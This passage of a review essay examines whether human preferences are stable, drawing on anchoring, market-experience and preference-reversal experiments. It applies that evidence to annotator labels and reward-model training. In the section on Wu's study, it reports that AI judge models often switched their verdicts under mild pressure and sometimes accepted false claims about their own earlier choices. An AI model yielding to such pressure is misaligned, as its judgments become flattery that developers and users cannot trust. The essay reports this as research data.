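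If they are right, anchoring happens mostly because people mistake the anchor for information about value. People could have settled tastes and still bid more for a wine because a number made them think it was expensive. But they classify only their own work and the study by Fudenberg and colleagues as using clearly uninformative anchors. They put the Tom Sawyer experiment with odd and even digits in the "questionable" group, although it is hard to see what those students could have learned about Whitman from their digit.

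Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tested whether differences in procedure explain the conflicting results. Some students used their social security number as an anchor and others drew a card from a numbered deck, and some took part in class and others in a laboratory. Neither the source of the number nor the setting mattered. In their three experiments, each extra dollar on the anchor raised bids by 19 to 26 cents.

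They did find that anchors within the range of prices people would consider have more effect. Almost nobody in their first experiment would pay $25 for a box of chocolates, so it made little difference whether the anchor was $25 or $75. This is roughly what the account based on an acceptable range predicts, and it may partly explain the null result at UCLA, where bids were low.

*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, is the most complete summary and combines 53 studies. The average correlation between anchor and valuation was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34), which means the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in what people say they would pay. The correlation was 0.21 for explicitly random anchors, which in the paper include social security numbers. Results differed far more between studies than chance would produce, and later studies tended to find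 smaller effects.

The anchoring effect is probably real but smaller than the 2003 bids suggest, so it is too strong to say that people have no idea what a keyboard is worth to them. The original finding that people value similar items in a consistent order has held up better. In both experiments where Yoon and colleagues gave each student a single anchor, the average bid was higher for a fancy dinner than for a normal one, and higher for the keyboard than for the mouse, in every fifth of the anchors. The order of the keyboard and the fancy dinner changed between the lowest and highest fifths in both experiments, but in opposite directions. That looks more like noise than an effect of the anchor, and the same may be true of the rare wine and the book.

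### Anchoring a tradeoff between unlike things

The last experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* is a better test with unlike things, and it involved no prices. Ariely and colleagues had 59 people taste a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listen to the scream. They asked half of them whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup or hear one minute of the scream, and asked the other half the same question about three minutes. Everyone then made a long series of choices between a drink and a scream.

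The anchor still affected people when they were asked for choices instead of prices. On average, people in the one-minute group preferred the scream to the drink if the scream lasted no more than 82 seconds. In the three-minute group, the limit was 162 seconds. Both groups would endure a longer scream to avoid a larger drink. But given a choice between the drink and two minutes of the scream, a typical member of the one-minute group would choose the drink, while a typical member of the three-minute group would choose the scream.

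Anchors may mostly affect the exchange rate that the anchoring question mentions, such as noise against money. After the experiment with the longer screams, students ranked the scream among other annoyances, such as missing a bus, and the anchor did not affect its rank. In the experiment with three sounds, 72% of one group and 64% of the other chose the sound over having a finger squeezed in a vise, a difference that could easily be chance. But with so few participants, this second result is weak evidence that anchors don't affect choices between pains.

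### What cancels in a reward model and what does not

Pairwise training protects a reward model from one kind of arbitrariness. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two responses' values, so anything that raises an annotator's values for both by the same amount cancels out. If a generous mood raises A from 7 to 9 and B from 6 to 8, the annotator is as likely to pick A as before. An influence that multiplies values, as the anchors for screams roughly did, would not cancel completely. Multiplying the original values by 1.5 widens the gap from 1 to 1.5, so the annotator still favors A but picks it 82% of the time instead of 73%.

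Separate ratings can put two responses in the wrong order. Suppose an annotator in a generous mood sees only B and rates it 8, while another annotator with the same tastes but no generous mood sees only A and rates it 7. A reward model trained on these ratings would score B higher, although both annotators would pick A in a direct comparison. The same thing can happen with the 2003 bids. Students with the lowest digits bid $16.09 for the keyboard, and students with the highest digits bid $26.18 for the trackball. Someone who saw only those two numbers would wrongly conclude that people prefer the trackball. A developer can avoid the problem by having the same annotator rate both responses under the same conditions and using only the difference between the ratings.

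*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* describes four experiments on anchoring in judgment, with 898 participants. Anchoring disappeared in the two experiments that replaced the usual format with a visual scale or a choice between two answers, which is some further reason to prefer choices. But the drink and scream examples show that choices can still depend on an anchor when the options involve a tradeoff, because the anchor changes the value of one option relative to the other.

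Suppose annotators compare a complete answer with a brief one that takes less time to read. Let each minute of reading cost one point, and borrow the limits from the drink experiment, so that completeness is worth 82 seconds of reading after a low anchor and 162 seconds after a high one. The formula then predicts how often annotators pick the complete answer:

| Extra reading time | After the low anchor | After the high anchor |
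|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 70% | 90% |
| 120 seconds | 35% | 67% |

When the complete answer takes 30 seconds longer, most annotators choose it after either the low or the high anchor. A reward model that scores the brief answer higher therefore misses a preference they show under both conditions. When the complete answer takes two minutes longer, the majority's choice depends on the anchor, so a reward model trained on choices made after one anchor contradicts the majority after the other. The low anchor may have lowered the value of completeness, or the high one may have raised it. We can't tell which from the choices alone, even if every annotator is perfectly consistent.

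## Whether experience, familiarity and higher stakes make preferences stable

Most people in the anchoring experiments were new to the task and had only a few dollars at stake. Their valuations might have become more stable with more practice, more familiar goods or higher stakes. Plott's discovered preference hypothesis predicts that practice with real incentives would have this effect. But answers can also become stable because people copy a price or fall into a habit, so stability alone doesn't show that people have discovered a preference.

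### Sports-card dealers who swap more readily

In 2003 the economist John List reported an experiment at a sports-card show. He gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have accepted, since about half would have received the one they liked less. Roughly 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with 23% of other visitors. In a later experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, the people who traded cards most often were again less reluctant to swap.

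Frequent traders may be people who never minded swapping. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011) reports a field experiment designed to rule this out by giving people market experience they would not otherwise have had. List concluded that experience alone can remove the anomaly.

It is less clear what List's traders learned from experience. Trading baseball cards would not have taught them whether they like mugs more than chocolate. Engelmann and Hollard (2010) distinguish uncertainty about which item one wants from uncertainty about trading itself, such as the fear of being cheated. They suspected that uncertainty about trading causes most of the reluctance to trade, and found that people who had been through a series of forced exchanges later swapped freely. List's results are therefore good evidence that experience makes people more willing to trade, but weak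 evidence that it gives them a stable ranking of the goods. List (2002) also found a limit to the effect of experience, since even professional dealers could value a set of cards more highly than the same set with a few lower-quality cards added.

### Preference reversals in repeated auctions

A better test is whether experience stops people from choosing the safe bet but putting a higher price on the long shot. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in a second-price auction, where the seller with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest price. In the first round people showed this reversal whether or not they were playing for money. After five rounds their prices generally agreed with their choices, and the reversal was no more common than its opposite.

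Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the change. Cox and Grether also had people price bets individually, selling only if a randomly drawn offer at least matched their price. The results resembled the auction's in the first round but differed by the fifth. Something about the auction mattered, perhaps the prices that other people's bids produced.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, found that moderate market experience removed the usual preference reversals, but that further experience produced the opposite kind, in which people choose the long shot and put a higher price on the safe bet. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first few rounds uncover a ranking people already have, since later rounds should then have left it unchanged. They also found strong evidence that people lowered their bids after bad outcomes. Long shots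 usually lose, so this habit could push their prices down past the point where prices and choices agree.

*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes experiments with a harsher lesson, in which people who reversed their preferences had to make a series of trades that lost them money. They soon learned to give consistent answers, and a later study found that this consistency carried over to hypothetical bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden point out that ordinary shoppers rarely meet anyone who exploits their inconsistencies this way.

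### The shaping hypothesis

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden offer another explanation of why answers become consistent. According to their shaping hypothesis, people in repeated markets move their valuations toward the prices they have seen, even when those prices carry no information about what the good is worth to them. This can happen if their preferences are imprecise at first and they use the market price as a cue.

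A made-up auction shows how shaping could remove a preference reversal. Let $a_t$ be a seller's asking price in round $t$ and $p$ the market price. Suppose each seller moves halfway toward the market price after every round:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + 0.5\,(p - a_t)$$

Five sellers ask $2.50, $3, $6, $7 and $9 for the long shot, so the second-lowest price is $3. For the safe bet they ask $3, $3.30, $3.50, $3.60 and $3.70, so the price is $3.30. Both market prices stay the same from round to round, because the seller who sets the price has no reason to move. The seller in the middle of both lists changes as follows:

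| Round | Asking price for the long shot | Asking price for the safe bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $3.50 |
| 2 | $4.50 | $3.40 |
| 3 | $3.75 | $3.35 |
| 4 | $3.38 | $3.33 |
| 5 | $3.19 | $3.31 |

If this seller prefers the safe bet when choosing, the reversal has disappeared by the fifth round, although the seller has learned nothing about either bet. The long shot's price falls further than the safe bet's because its large prize allows a wider range of prices, and a second-price auction moves sellers toward the bottom of that range. Cox and Grether used this auction design, and Loomes and colleagues note that asking prices there followed earlier market prices.

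In their own experiment, they removed the downward pull by using the median bid or asking price as the market price. If everyone moves toward the median, the median doesn't change, so shaping can't explain a change in the market price. They had 175 students buy and sell two bets over six rounds. The long shot offered a 19% chance of £18, and the safe bet an 81% chance of £4. At the end, the students chose between the two bets.

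| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between selling and buying price, long shot | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Gap between selling and buying price, safe bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Usual reversals when selling | 49 | 42 |
| Opposite reversals when selling | 10 | 19 |
| Usual reversals when buying | 39 | 41 |
| Opposite reversals when buying | 10 | 12 |

The gaps, which compare the traders who set the market price, had nearly closed by the sixth round. But the total number of reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 when traders were selling and from 49 to 53 when they were buying.

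Loomes and his co-authors suggest that the auctions corrected misunderstandings about trading. Someone who asks too much in the hope of a better deal fails to sell, and can learn from that. But if people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward too little, they can't learn from the auction that the method is wrong. This seems the best explanation of why one inconsistency faded and the other persisted.

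### Telling discovery from shaping

Both discovery and shaping can move people's valuations toward the market price. If a seller asks too much and misses a profitable sale, lowering the asking price corrects a mistake and also brings it closer to the market price. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to give randomly chosen groups different price histories, then let mistakes cost them money. The groups should converge on the same values under discovery, but some of the difference between them should remain under shaping.

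*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) tested whether repeated auctions remove the effect of an earlier price cue, using 204 students. In one experiment, each student could sell a bet with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50. Before the first auction, students predicted the price in another group by picking from a list of ranges. Some groups saw a list that displayed high prices most prominently, and the others saw one that displayed low prices most prominently. In the first round, the average market price was £10.19 in the groups that saw the high list and £6.90 in the others. After eight rounds, the prices were £6.33 and £4.38, so the gap had shrunk from £3.29 to £1.95.

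The other experiment isolated shaping by making costly mistakes rare. Some students owned a bet with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9, which pays £3.40 on average. Without telling them, the experimenters put these students in markets with people who owned better bets, so the price was always between £7 and £9. Most sold easily every time and had no mistakes to correct. Even so, their median asking price rose from £4.40 to £6.45 over eight rounds, while in ordinary markets for the same bet it fell from £4.00 to £3.70.

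The experimenters then moved these students to markets in which everyone owned the same bet, where they could miss a sale by asking too much. Before they had seen any new prices, their median asking price dropped to £5.40. After eight more rounds the average market price was £4.42, still above the £3.68 that the ordinary markets had reached.

Eight rounds may be too few for prices to settle, so Isoni and colleagues estimated where prices were heading. The estimates still differed between the groups in both experiments, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. The sudden drop when students changed markets is better evidence for discovery, since it suggests they had some sense that their prices had drifted too high.

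Isoni and his co-authors propose that people know only a range for what something is worth to them. If someone is sure that a bet is worth between £3.50 and £4.50 to them, trading in a market can lead them to correct an asking price of £6, but it gives them no reason to change one of £4.40. Past prices can then determine where in the range their valuation ends up. Ariely and colleagues used a similar range of acceptable prices to explain anchoring, and Isoni and his co-authors add that experience can correct answers outside the range.

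The evidence for shaping is mixed. Tufano also found that people moved their bids toward earlier prices that should have been irrelevant, but Braga and colleagues found little sign of this in their auctions. Loomes and colleagues discuss an earlier study of sandwich auctions, which found small shaping effects that disappeared when people had fuller information about the food.

### Practice with hard and easy choices

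Familiarity with a kind of option might make preferences more stable even without a market. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tested this in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, using unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points listeners earned. They divided 84 students into four groups. The first read descriptions of noises, and the second also heard them. The third made easy choices between noises that were equally loud and long but earned different numbers of points. The fourth made hard choices that required a tradeoff.

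All the students then made 45 choices among new noises and later rated the noises. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted the ratings. In the three groups without practice at hard choices, contradictions became significantly less common over the 45 choices. The group that had made hard choices showed no significant decline, which Hoeffler and Ariely take as a sign that its preferences had already stabilized. But the groups did not differ significantly in total contradictions in the planned comparisons, so the evidence that hard choices are better at stabilizing preferences is suggestive at most.

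The effect on confidence was clearer. Students who had practiced on easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who had practiced on hard ones, although their choices were no more consistent. They may have taken the ease of the task as a sign that they knew their own tastes.

In another experiment, 39 students chose from 12 sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. The share of choices that contradicted the ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. The improvement was modest, since random choices from three options would contradict a strict ranking about 67% of the time.

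This measure of stability has another weakness. The students gave their ratings last, so their later choices were closer in time to the ratings and would contradict them less even if the students' tastes were still drifting. To show that preferences had settled, researchers would need to test people again later. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that experience can change tastes as well as settle them, as when people who began with sweet, light beers come to prefer bitter ones. An experienced drinker may have a very stable preference for bitter beer, but this doesn't show that they preferred it all along.

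### Higher stakes

In 1973, Lichtenstein and Slovic replicated their finding of preference reversals with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The result is striking because the gamblers had experience with bets and were playing for their own money. *Preference Reversals* (2010) reports that adding incentives made little difference to the overall rate of reversals, though researchers still argue about whether incentives make people more consistent.

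Few researchers can afford to test very high stakes. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested them with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a bonus of about $130 exceeded a typical participant's monthly income. Some students could win this amount for a correct answer, while others could win only a hundredth of it. Students offered the larger bonus spent 39% longer on each question, but their answers were barely better. The main exception was a pair of questions with tempting wrong answers, on which the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%.

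Anchoring was as strong as before. The researchers used students' phone numbers and birth years to generate an anchor of about 20 or about 80, then asked for estimates such as how many minutes light takes to get from the Sun to Jupiter. The higher anchor raised estimates by about 30 with either bonus.

Enke and colleagues show that people can try harder and still be swayed by an anchor. They deliberately left out tasks that depend on preferences and used only questions with correct answers, so their results don't directly show how stakes affect preferences. But extra effort seems even less likely to help someone decide how much a life saved is worth, because they may not know what would count as getting it right.

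Higher stakes can also change what people are choosing between. Enke and colleagues cite experiments in which people's choices between gambles changed considerably when the amounts grew. Someone may reasonably accept a risk with $2 and refuse it with $200. The $200 choice then reflects a preference about a different gamble, so it doesn't show that the $2 choice was a mistake.

### When a value is hard to work out

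Extra effort may fail because people don't know how to turn the information they have into a value. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call people's awareness of this problem cognitive uncertainty. They measure it by asking people how sure they are that their answer reflects what an option is worth to them. People who are less sure respond less to changes in probabilities, as though they were staying close to a middling answer.

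A simple version of the idea can produce a preference reversal. Let $v$ be what a bet is worth to someone, $d$ a default answer such as half the prize, and $k$ the weight they give to the default because they are unsure:

$$\text{price} = (1-k)\,v + k\,d$$

Someone might value the long shot in Loomes and colleagues' experiment at £3.10 and the safe bet at £3.20. With $k = 0.1$ and defaults of £9 and £2 respectively, this person prices the long shot at £3.69 and the safe bet at £3.08. If they choose according to $v$, they pick the safe bet but price the long shot higher, so their preference reverses even though their values never change.

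This example favors the view that preferences exist and people report them with error, but only because it assumes that $v$ exists. Someone who has no value for a bet might answer entirely from the default and feel just as unsure, so we can't tell from a person's uncertainty whether they failed to find their value or don't have one.

Ryan Oprea tried to avoid this problem in 2024 by using tasks with a known answer. He compared lotteries, which pay the contents of one randomly chosen box, with "mirrors", which pay the average of all the boxes for certain. Valuing a mirror takes only arithmetic, but people made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. Oprea concluded that the difficulty of valuing gambles, more than any attitude to risk, explains many familiar patterns in how people choose between them.

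Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu objected in 2025 that about three-quarters of Oprea's participants had made errors on questions testing their understanding of the instructions. Those who made none mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the familiar patterns with lotteries. The objection is serious because people who mistake a mirror for a lottery will value the two alike. It leaves open how much of the instability in people's answers comes from difficulty, but careful instructions clearly matter.

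### Annotators who judge a text once

A typical annotator compares two unfamiliar responses once, for a small payment, and never has to use either. Annotators therefore mostly lack the correction that markets provide, where people lose money by misjudging what they want. Paying annotators more might help them catch obvious errors, as with the trick questions in Nairobi, but would probably do less to help them choose between a complete answer and a brief one.

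Annotators' confidence ratings may also fail to show which of their preferences are stable. If practice on easy choices raises confidence without making people more consistent, an annotator who has just judged several easy pairs may feel too sure about a hard one.

Experienced annotators can judge very differently from novices. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and ordinary readers to compare passages by human authors with AI imitations. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained the AI on an author's complete works, the trained writers preferred its imitations. The experts seem to have noticed differences that many other readers missed or didn't mind. But this doesn't show that the experts' preferences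 were more stable. Testing that would require both groups to judge the same passages again.

Training can also make annotators agree without revealing what they wanted beforehand. Suppose a developer gives two random groups of annotators different examples of good answers, brief ones for one group and thorough ones for the other. If each group learns to favor answers like its examples, a reward model trained on either group's choices could predict that group's choices very well and still contradict the other's. The developer could test whether the training had revealed a preference or produced one by having both groups use the answers for real tasks and then judge new pairs. If the groups still disagreed, the examples had probably shaped their preferences.

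## How far the labels that train reward models depend on the way they are collected

Developers rarely show an annotator the same responses twice, so it is usually impossible to tell from training data whether a person would give the same label again. A few researchers have found repeated items in existing data, or collected labels in different ways and compared them. They report a lot of instability, but it is harder to tell how much comes from people who had no preference to report.

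### Answers from people with no opinion

In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated, as if many of them had answered at random. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter is called a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that responses change greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

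Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' labels into four categories. Non-attitudes carry no information about what the annotator values. Constructed preferences carry some, because they show which considerations the annotator noticed at the time. Measurement artifacts arise when the annotator misreads the response or the task. Genuine preferences reflect the annotator's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled. Ghafouri and colleagues would tell the categories apart by testing how consistently a person answers, including across different questions about the same value.

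### A greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

They first applied this idea to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. They looked for near-identical exchanges that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 cases among 683 candidates. But more than half of these cases involved different text. Of the 135 with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical responses, and only 44 of those came from the same chatbot.

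Those 44 cases are the main evidence. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like, and none of the 18 involving tastes, values or tasks.

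That pattern partly results from how they classified the cases, because they called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference that might explain the scores. They also acknowledge that they studied only inconsistent scores, so the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers compared ratings for three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. The two ratings differed by 15 points or less in about 71% of cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

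The two reactor prompts also received different average ratings, about 80 and 65. The wording may have swayed people, or some annotators may have seen the first prompt, on how to "rapidly increase reactivity," as sabotage and the second, on how to maximize power output, as recklessness. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

### What the 18.6% figure measures

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes and calculated, for each annotator and theme,

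$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random}}$$

This measure of inconsistency compares an annotator's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose a theme has five prompts about cruelty to animals, from mild to graphic. One annotator rates all of them 90, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first has an inconsistency of zero and the second a much higher one, although each might repeat their own ratings next month. The second annotator may just be paying more attention to severity.

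This matters for the claim that inconsistency is biased toward leniency. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other annotators did, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. People with unstable views may be more lenient, or strict people may judge by topic while lenient people judge case by case.

To count reversals, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine both counts, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts and 28 is 18.6% of about 150. The result shows that the two halves judge harm differently, but not which half's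 ratings are closer to what people prefer. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

### Whether consistency is a fair test

A weak preference can fail a consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. If the probability of picking A is $p$ each time, the probability of making the same pick twice is

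$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For $p = 0.75$ this is 62.5%, compared with 50% for someone who picks at random. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator. With 20 items, the person with weak preferences would match their earlier picks 12.5 times on average, and the person with none 10 times. Chance alone often moves such a count by two or three, so the test can detect an annotator whose answers are mostly random on a large set of items but can't reliably separate weak preferences from none.

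Scores add another problem, because a score of 10 or 100 for one greeting doesn't rank it above or below any other. An annotator may have used the scale differently on different days and still have preferred a friendly greeting to a rude one every time. To find out whether that preference was stable, one would have to ask the annotator to compare the two greetings more than once.

An annotator can also pass a consistency test without having the preference the developer wants to measure. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will label consistently, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid label. Even "necessary" seems too strong if preferences can change with context, as when someone prefers soup in January and ice cream in July. Inconsistency is a good reason not to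 rely on a single label, but a weaker reason to conclude that the annotator had no preference.

### Choices swapped in secret

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators with a trick that psychologists had used with photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had picked and asked why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the person's explanation didn't mention that the response was the wrong one.

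People's failure to notice the swap shows that they often lose track of which text they picked, but it is weaker evidence about whether a preference guided the pick. The page showed one unfamiliar text with nothing to compare it to, so people could notice the swap only by remembering what they had read. Someone may pick a text for good reasons and still not notice when a similar one replaces it.

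The explanations give a mixed picture. AI raters, whose classifications Wu checked by hand, traced them to one response or the other:

| What the explanation described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The response the person had picked | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |
| The person reported the swap | 9.0% |

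When participants missed a swap and their explanation could be traced to one of the two responses, it matched their original pick 62% of the time. One participant praised a response for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the response they had picked but not of the swapped-in one. These participants still remembered something that had appealed to them. The explanations that matched the swapped-in response support Wu's case better, since those participants praised features their own choice lacked. But they could have chosen for one reason and made up another afterwards, so this casts more doubt on their explanations than on their choices.

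Failing to notice a swap also doesn't put a wrong label into the training data, because annotation platforms don't normally swap people's choices. Whether people would make the same pick if they saw the pair again is more relevant, but Wu leaves that to future work. In earlier experiments with faces that Wu cites, the swapped choices carried over into what people chose later, which suggests that believing you chose something can make you prefer it.

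Wu also tested fifteen AI models as judges, all of them older than today's leading models. After each model had compared two responses and explained its choice, a follow-up message calmly said it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the models first gave their choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still caught nearly every false attribution. This test is hard to compare with the one on human annotators because only the models could reread the conversation.

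Mild pressure had a larger effect. When the message credited the model with the right choice but said the other response was much better, the median model changed its answer 91% of the time. A label from such a judge depends heavily on whether the prompt hints at the desired answer.

### Training on reversed labels

Reversing labels on purpose gives some indication of how much damage unstable labels could do to a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the labels on about 160,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model predicted held-back labels only 0.9 percentage points less accurately. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses had halved by the time 16% of the labels were reversed. The larger model's gap halved at 33%.

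Wu sees a hidden failure here, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts most of this. If people pick A with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of the labels is reversed at random, the data show A winning with probability

$$p' = s + (1 - 2s)\,p$$

As long as $s$ is below one half, $p'$ is above one half whenever $p$ is. The gap between the scores shrinks, but the ranking stays the same. The table shows this for two responses whose true gap is 1, next to the accuracy that Wu's smaller model lost:

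| Labels reversed | Share of labels favoring A | Gap between scores | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

High accuracy is therefore a fair sign that random errors have mostly left the rankings intact, but not that the rankings were right to begin with. Systematic errors are worse. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the pairs with the largest gaps. Annotators also seem most likely to waver on close pairs, but an annotator who wavers gives some labels each way, whereas Wu reversed every close pair selected.

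Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and judged the picks with a "gold" reward model trained on the same labels before any were reversed. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, although the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew. This test can show that the corrupted models depart from the original labels, but if annotators had made up those labels on the spot, or a hurried procedure had biased them, the gold model would have the same fault.

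### Displays, training and the wording of the question

Some researchers have deliberately influenced the labels people give. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and three co-authors taught people a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared short stretches of driving.

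Which stretch is better depends on whether one counts only the points earned so far or also those still to come. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves and collects a coin, for −2 points, but ends four moves from the destination. Another makes three moves without a coin, for −3 points, and ends one move away. The first has earned more so far, but the second will finish two points ahead if both drive well from there.

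The researchers tried to steer people toward one of these ways of judging. Showing people the points earned so far, or how far each stretch fell short of the best possible driving, moved their choices toward the measure shown. Training people to calculate one of the measures had the same effect in a test with ten people per group. Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly shifted choices toward points earned, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made little difference. In a version of the game with random tunnels, another wording significantly shifted choices toward a measure it wasn't meant to promote.

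The researchers assume that none of this changed what people wanted, only how they expressed it. That is reasonable in their game, because they told everyone what the points were worth. But nobody can give annotators a correct table of points for comparing a gentle and a blunt reply to a grieving user. If a new question changed which reply people picked, their picks alone wouldn't show whether the question had changed how they expressed an existing preference or helped to create one.

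Labels can also change because people's beliefs change. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare videos of a self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Some had first watched the car drive well and others had watched it crash. When people answered with extreme confidence, those who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no such video. This instability doesn't mean that people lack preferences, since someone who always wants to arrive quickly and safely should prefer a slower route if the driver is bad.

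### Ratings against comparisons

Preference reversals have a close counterpart in feedback data. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings of single responses on a seven-point scale and separate comparisons of the same responses in pairs. The ratings and comparisons implied different preferences for 58% of pairs when people judged them and 59% when GPT-3.5 did.

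Some of these mismatches are not preference reversals, because "equal" was one of three possible answers. Rating two responses 6 and then picking the first counts as a disagreement, and ties in the ratings are likely because people gave many responses the top score of 7. Some mismatch would also occur without a change of method, since a fourth person's comparisons agreed with the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". The mismatched pairs also tended to be closer in quality.

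The results after training are better evidence that the collection method matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select responses from a language model. Which reward model looked better depended on how people judged the selected responses. When people compared responses, selecting with the comparison-trained model raised the language model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and selecting with the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated responses, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively. In some cases, annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred more accurate ones when comparing. Similarly, in the traffic programs, the response format changed how much weight people gave to each attribute.

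Newer work mostly favors comparisons because they remove differences in how annotators use a rating scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judging aesthetic quality agreed more closely with the group's ranking when they compared items than when they scored them one at a time. When scoring, one annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Closer agreement between annotators doesn't show that any one of them would answer the same way twice.

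Studies of AI judges show why neither scores nor comparisons are enough alone. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs that a reference standard ranked. When asked to compare the same pairs, it almost always picked one response, and the pick matched the reference 78.5% of the time, so a tie can hide a real difference. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two smaller models often changed their pick when the comparison was repeated if their scores for the two responses were nearly equal, so a pick doesn't always reflect a real difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) found cycles in AI judges' comparisons and traced most violations of transitivity to ties.

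According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), the pairs that produce most of this inconsistency often matter least for recovering an overall ranking. Swapping two neighbors barely changes a long ranking. Close comparisons matter much more when a reward model has to choose among 64 similar responses, so the result is compatible with Wu's finding that reversing close pairs does the most damage.

### Which labels look stable

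The most direct evidence comes from showing people the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices:

| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
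| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

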